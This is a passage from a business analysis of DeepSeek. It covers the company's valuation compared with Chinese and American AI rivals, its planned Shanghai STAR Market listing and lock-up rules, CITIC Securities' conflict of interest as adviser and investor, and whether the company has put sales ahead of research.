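The ratios for Zhipu and MiniMax are too high because they compare June share prices with revenue from the winter or early spring, and Zhipu's revenue figure covers only its sales of model access. MiniMax announced in August that its annualised revenue had risen by 500%, according to TMTPost's *烧钱与营收并进，DeepSeek被曝前七个月收入4.75亿元*. Both companies' shares had also fallen far below their peaks by October.

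Anthropic's February ratio is out of date too. Yicai reported in headlines this autumn that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and that it was aiming for a listing worth a trillion, evidently in dollars. That would be about 15 times its annualised revenue. At DeepSeek's ratio, Anthropic would be worth about $6 trillion.

DeepSeek was therefore expensive by American standards but not compared with its Chinese rivals. It was also cheaper relative to its sales than in June, because investors in the second round paid 42.5% more per share while annualised revenue had at least doubled.

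Some investors told Caijing that the price of a company like DeepSeek depends more on its future models and its chance of achieving AGI than on its present cash flow, according to 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026). They may believe this, but nobody can check such a valuation, and the same reasoning would justify almost any price.

An investor who buys at this price and wants a return of 10% a year needs DeepSeek to be worth about $146 billion after five years. If investors then value it at 15 times annual revenue, as they do Anthropic, DeepSeek will need annual revenue of about $9.7 billion. That is nearly ten times the September rate, and reaching it would take growth of 58% a year for five years. Selling new shares in the meantime would raise the revenue needed.

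Growth like this is demanding, but Anthropic went from about $1 billion to $14 billion in little more than a year. DeepSeek's planned Huawei chips could also supply enough computing power. At 中财网's estimate of 118 yuan an hour per Ascend chip, the 160,000 chips planned for Inner Mongolia could bring in $9.7 billion a year while in use only about 40% of the time. Finding enough paying customers may be harder, especially if competition forces prices down.

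One capital-market insider expects a far higher valuation on the stock market. The unnamed source told 腾讯科技 that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5–2.5 trillion yuan once listed (*DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构*), or 220–370 times annual sales at September's rate. The source gave no calculation, and the outlet belongs to Tencent, DeepSeek's largest outside investor.

### The plan to list in Shanghai

Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list. In mid-July, a month after the June round closed, foreign media reported that DeepSeek was talking to accountants and banks about a listing in 2027, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. The company hoped to finish its accounts by the end of December and apply to list around the turn of the year.

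On 9 September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, China's largest broker, to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO*, 2026). A source told the 21st Century Business Herald that CITIC was already examining the company but the two had not signed a formal agreement (金融界, *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调*, 2026). Later that month DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao 严文韬, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. In November Liu said the target was still to apply at the end of 2026 and list in 2027.

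The Wall Street Journal reported in October that the listing could come early in 2027 (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*, 2026). That now looks optimistic. Before applying to list, a company must register for "tutoring", in which its broker prepares it to be a listed company (Yang Liang, *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO*, 2026). Tutoring normally takes at least three months, so DeepSeek would have had to start by the end of September to apply in December. None of the November reports mentions a registration. No news of an application had appeared by early December either, although the exchange has let some technology companies submit drafts confidentially since 2025.

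DeepSeek also has to convert from a limited company to a joint-stock company, but the November register entry still lists it as a limited company.

People close to the company said that Liang hoped to use the listing's proceeds for better incentives to keep important researchers, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). The article points to Zhipu, whose shares rose from HK$116.20 at its listing in January to as much as HK$2,980.

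But investors also need a listing, because without votes they can't force a sale of the company. The reports don't show whether investors asked for one, but DeepSeek would have found it much harder to raise 105.5 billion yuan without offering them a way to sell their shares.

### What the STAR Market requires

A company can list on the STAR Market without making a profit. One route requires an expected market value of at least 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million in the latest full year. DeepSeek's revenue in 2025 was about 48 million, so it can't use this route until its 2026 accounts are ready. If it applies in December, it will probably need another route, meant for companies with important technology but little revenue. Regulators opened that route to AI companies in 2025.

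DeepSeek may soon stop losing money. Liang reportedly told investors in May that $1 billion of sales might cover all its costs, and DeepSeek reached that rate in September. The chips it bought this year will make it harder to cover its costs.

DeepSeek meets the rule that the person in control must not have changed for two years, because Liang has controlled the company since it was founded. A company must normally have operated for three years, a condition DeepSeek met in July 2026. The exchange also expects a company's core technical staff to have been stable for two years, so regulators may ask about the researchers who left for ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi.

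Liang would keep control after a listing. A large company usually has to sell at least 10% of its shares to the public. At the second-round price, that would raise about 67 billion yuan and reduce Liang's share of the votes from 99.6% to about 90%.

Several holding periods would apply at once. The dates below assume that DeepSeek applies in early 2027 and lists on 1 July that year.

| Restriction | Who it covers | Earliest sale |
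|---|---|---|
| One year after listing | All existing shareholders | July 2028 |
| Three years after buying, for shares bought in the year before the application | Investors in both rounds | July to November 2029 |
| Three years after listing | The controlling shareholder and those acting with him | July 2030 |
| Five-year contract | June investors | June 2031, unless the listing ends it |

腾讯科技 reported in September that the lock-up for new investors in the second round was likely to be three years, to fit the listing rules, which matches the second row. The third row may matter more, because Liang controls both holding partnerships, and regulators usually apply the controlling shareholder's holding period to partnerships he runs. If they do so here, giving Liang their votes will also prevent the investors from selling before mid-2030, even if the five-year contract no longer applies.

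### CITIC as adviser and investor

CITIC Securities would sponsor DeepSeek's listing, and its investment arm owns about 1.3% of the company, for which it seems to have paid 8 billion yuan. As sponsor, the broker would have to check DeepSeek's accounts and vouch for the company to regulators and the public. This creates a conflict of interest, because a higher listing price would make CITIC's stake worth more. A price 10% above the second-round valuation would add 800 million yuan to the stake's value, perhaps more than CITIC's fees as sponsor.

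Chinese rules allow a sponsor to own shares in its client, but it must review and disclose the conflict of interest. If disclosure is not enough, an unrelated broker must join as the lead sponsor. The exchange requires a STAR Market sponsor to buy some of the shares on offer, so that the sponsor loses money if it sets the price too high.

The timing of CITIC's investment could be a bigger problem. A broker's investment arm generally may not buy into a company after the broker has agreed to advise on the company's listing or begun substantial work on it, whichever comes first. CITIC was examining DeepSeek by 9 September, but its investment entered the register only in November. It may have committed the money earlier, or it may have been examining DeepSeek for the investment rather than the listing. The rule might also explain why CITIC had not signed a listing agreement in September, though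 no report gives this reason.

### Has DeepSeek put sales before research?

In a 19 November article for the technology site Huxiu, Song argues that DeepSeek has given more weight to price and sales since it began raising money, while its models have slipped down the rankings. In January 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored R1 at 89, second overall and one point behind OpenAI's o1. On 27 October 2026 the latest version of V4.1 Flash scored 32 and ranked fourteenth.

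The scores can't be compared, because Artificial Analysis has replaced its index with a harder one, but the drop in rank is real. Although V4.1 Flash is DeepSeek's small model, DeepSeek said in September that it was better than V4-Pro, so fourteenth place is a fair measure of the best model DeepSeek offered. DeepSeek planned to send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from 14 September, but reversed the decision before it took effect, according to Yotta Labs (2026).

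V4.1 Flash had the highest scores in DeepSeek's comparison on several tests of practical work in software engineering, cybersecurity and office automation, but trailed the best American models on graduate-level science (Liu, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, 2026).

Song also doubts that low prices still set DeepSeek apart. Prices per million tokens of new input and of output show why:

| Model | Input (yuan) | Output (yuan) |
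|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 2 | 8 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 13 | 68 |

Bills can be high even when the price per token is low. One user of DeepSeek's agent software paid 54.77 yuan for 12 minutes of research on academic papers, because the main agent had started 42 other agents. Users also said they had to check weak answers or pay for a more expensive model to correct them.

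Hiring supports Song's view. The 150 or so jobs DeepSeek advertised in September were for the team behind Harness and equalled half its staff of about 300. In 2024 Liang was content to leave products to others. But in May he told investors that agents were this year's step towards AGI, and DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash specifically to work with Harness, so it is hard to separate the product from the research here.

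Song's strongest complaint is that DeepSeek had released no new flagship in almost seven months, while Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in November. But DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, before it had outside shareholders. In its release note, DeepSeek describes V4.1 Flash as the smallest model in a new family and says a V4.1 Pro is coming. A shortage of Nvidia chips for training could also delay a large model, whatever Liang's priorities are.

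DeepSeek has so far kept Liang's promise to continue publishing its models. The weights (a trained model's parameters) of the two V4 models and V4.1 Flash can be downloaded. The licence for V4.1 Flash allows commercial use, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. It is less clear whether the updated versions from August and October can also be downloaded.

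DeepSeek loses fewer sales by publishing the weights than one might expect. In its release note, it invites companies planning to run V4.1 Flash on 2,000 GPUs to get in touch, but few customers have that many. Smaller users can run the model themselves, but they will struggle to match DeepSeek's prices.

Investors cannot vote to change any of this, and no report describes them asking for higher prices or closed models. Their influence is more likely to grow as the listing approaches, since DeepSeek will have to publish its results regularly and its staff will watch the share price. V4.1 Pro will be the first new flagship since outsiders invested, and if DeepSeek keeps the model's weights private, Song's criticism will be much harder to answer.
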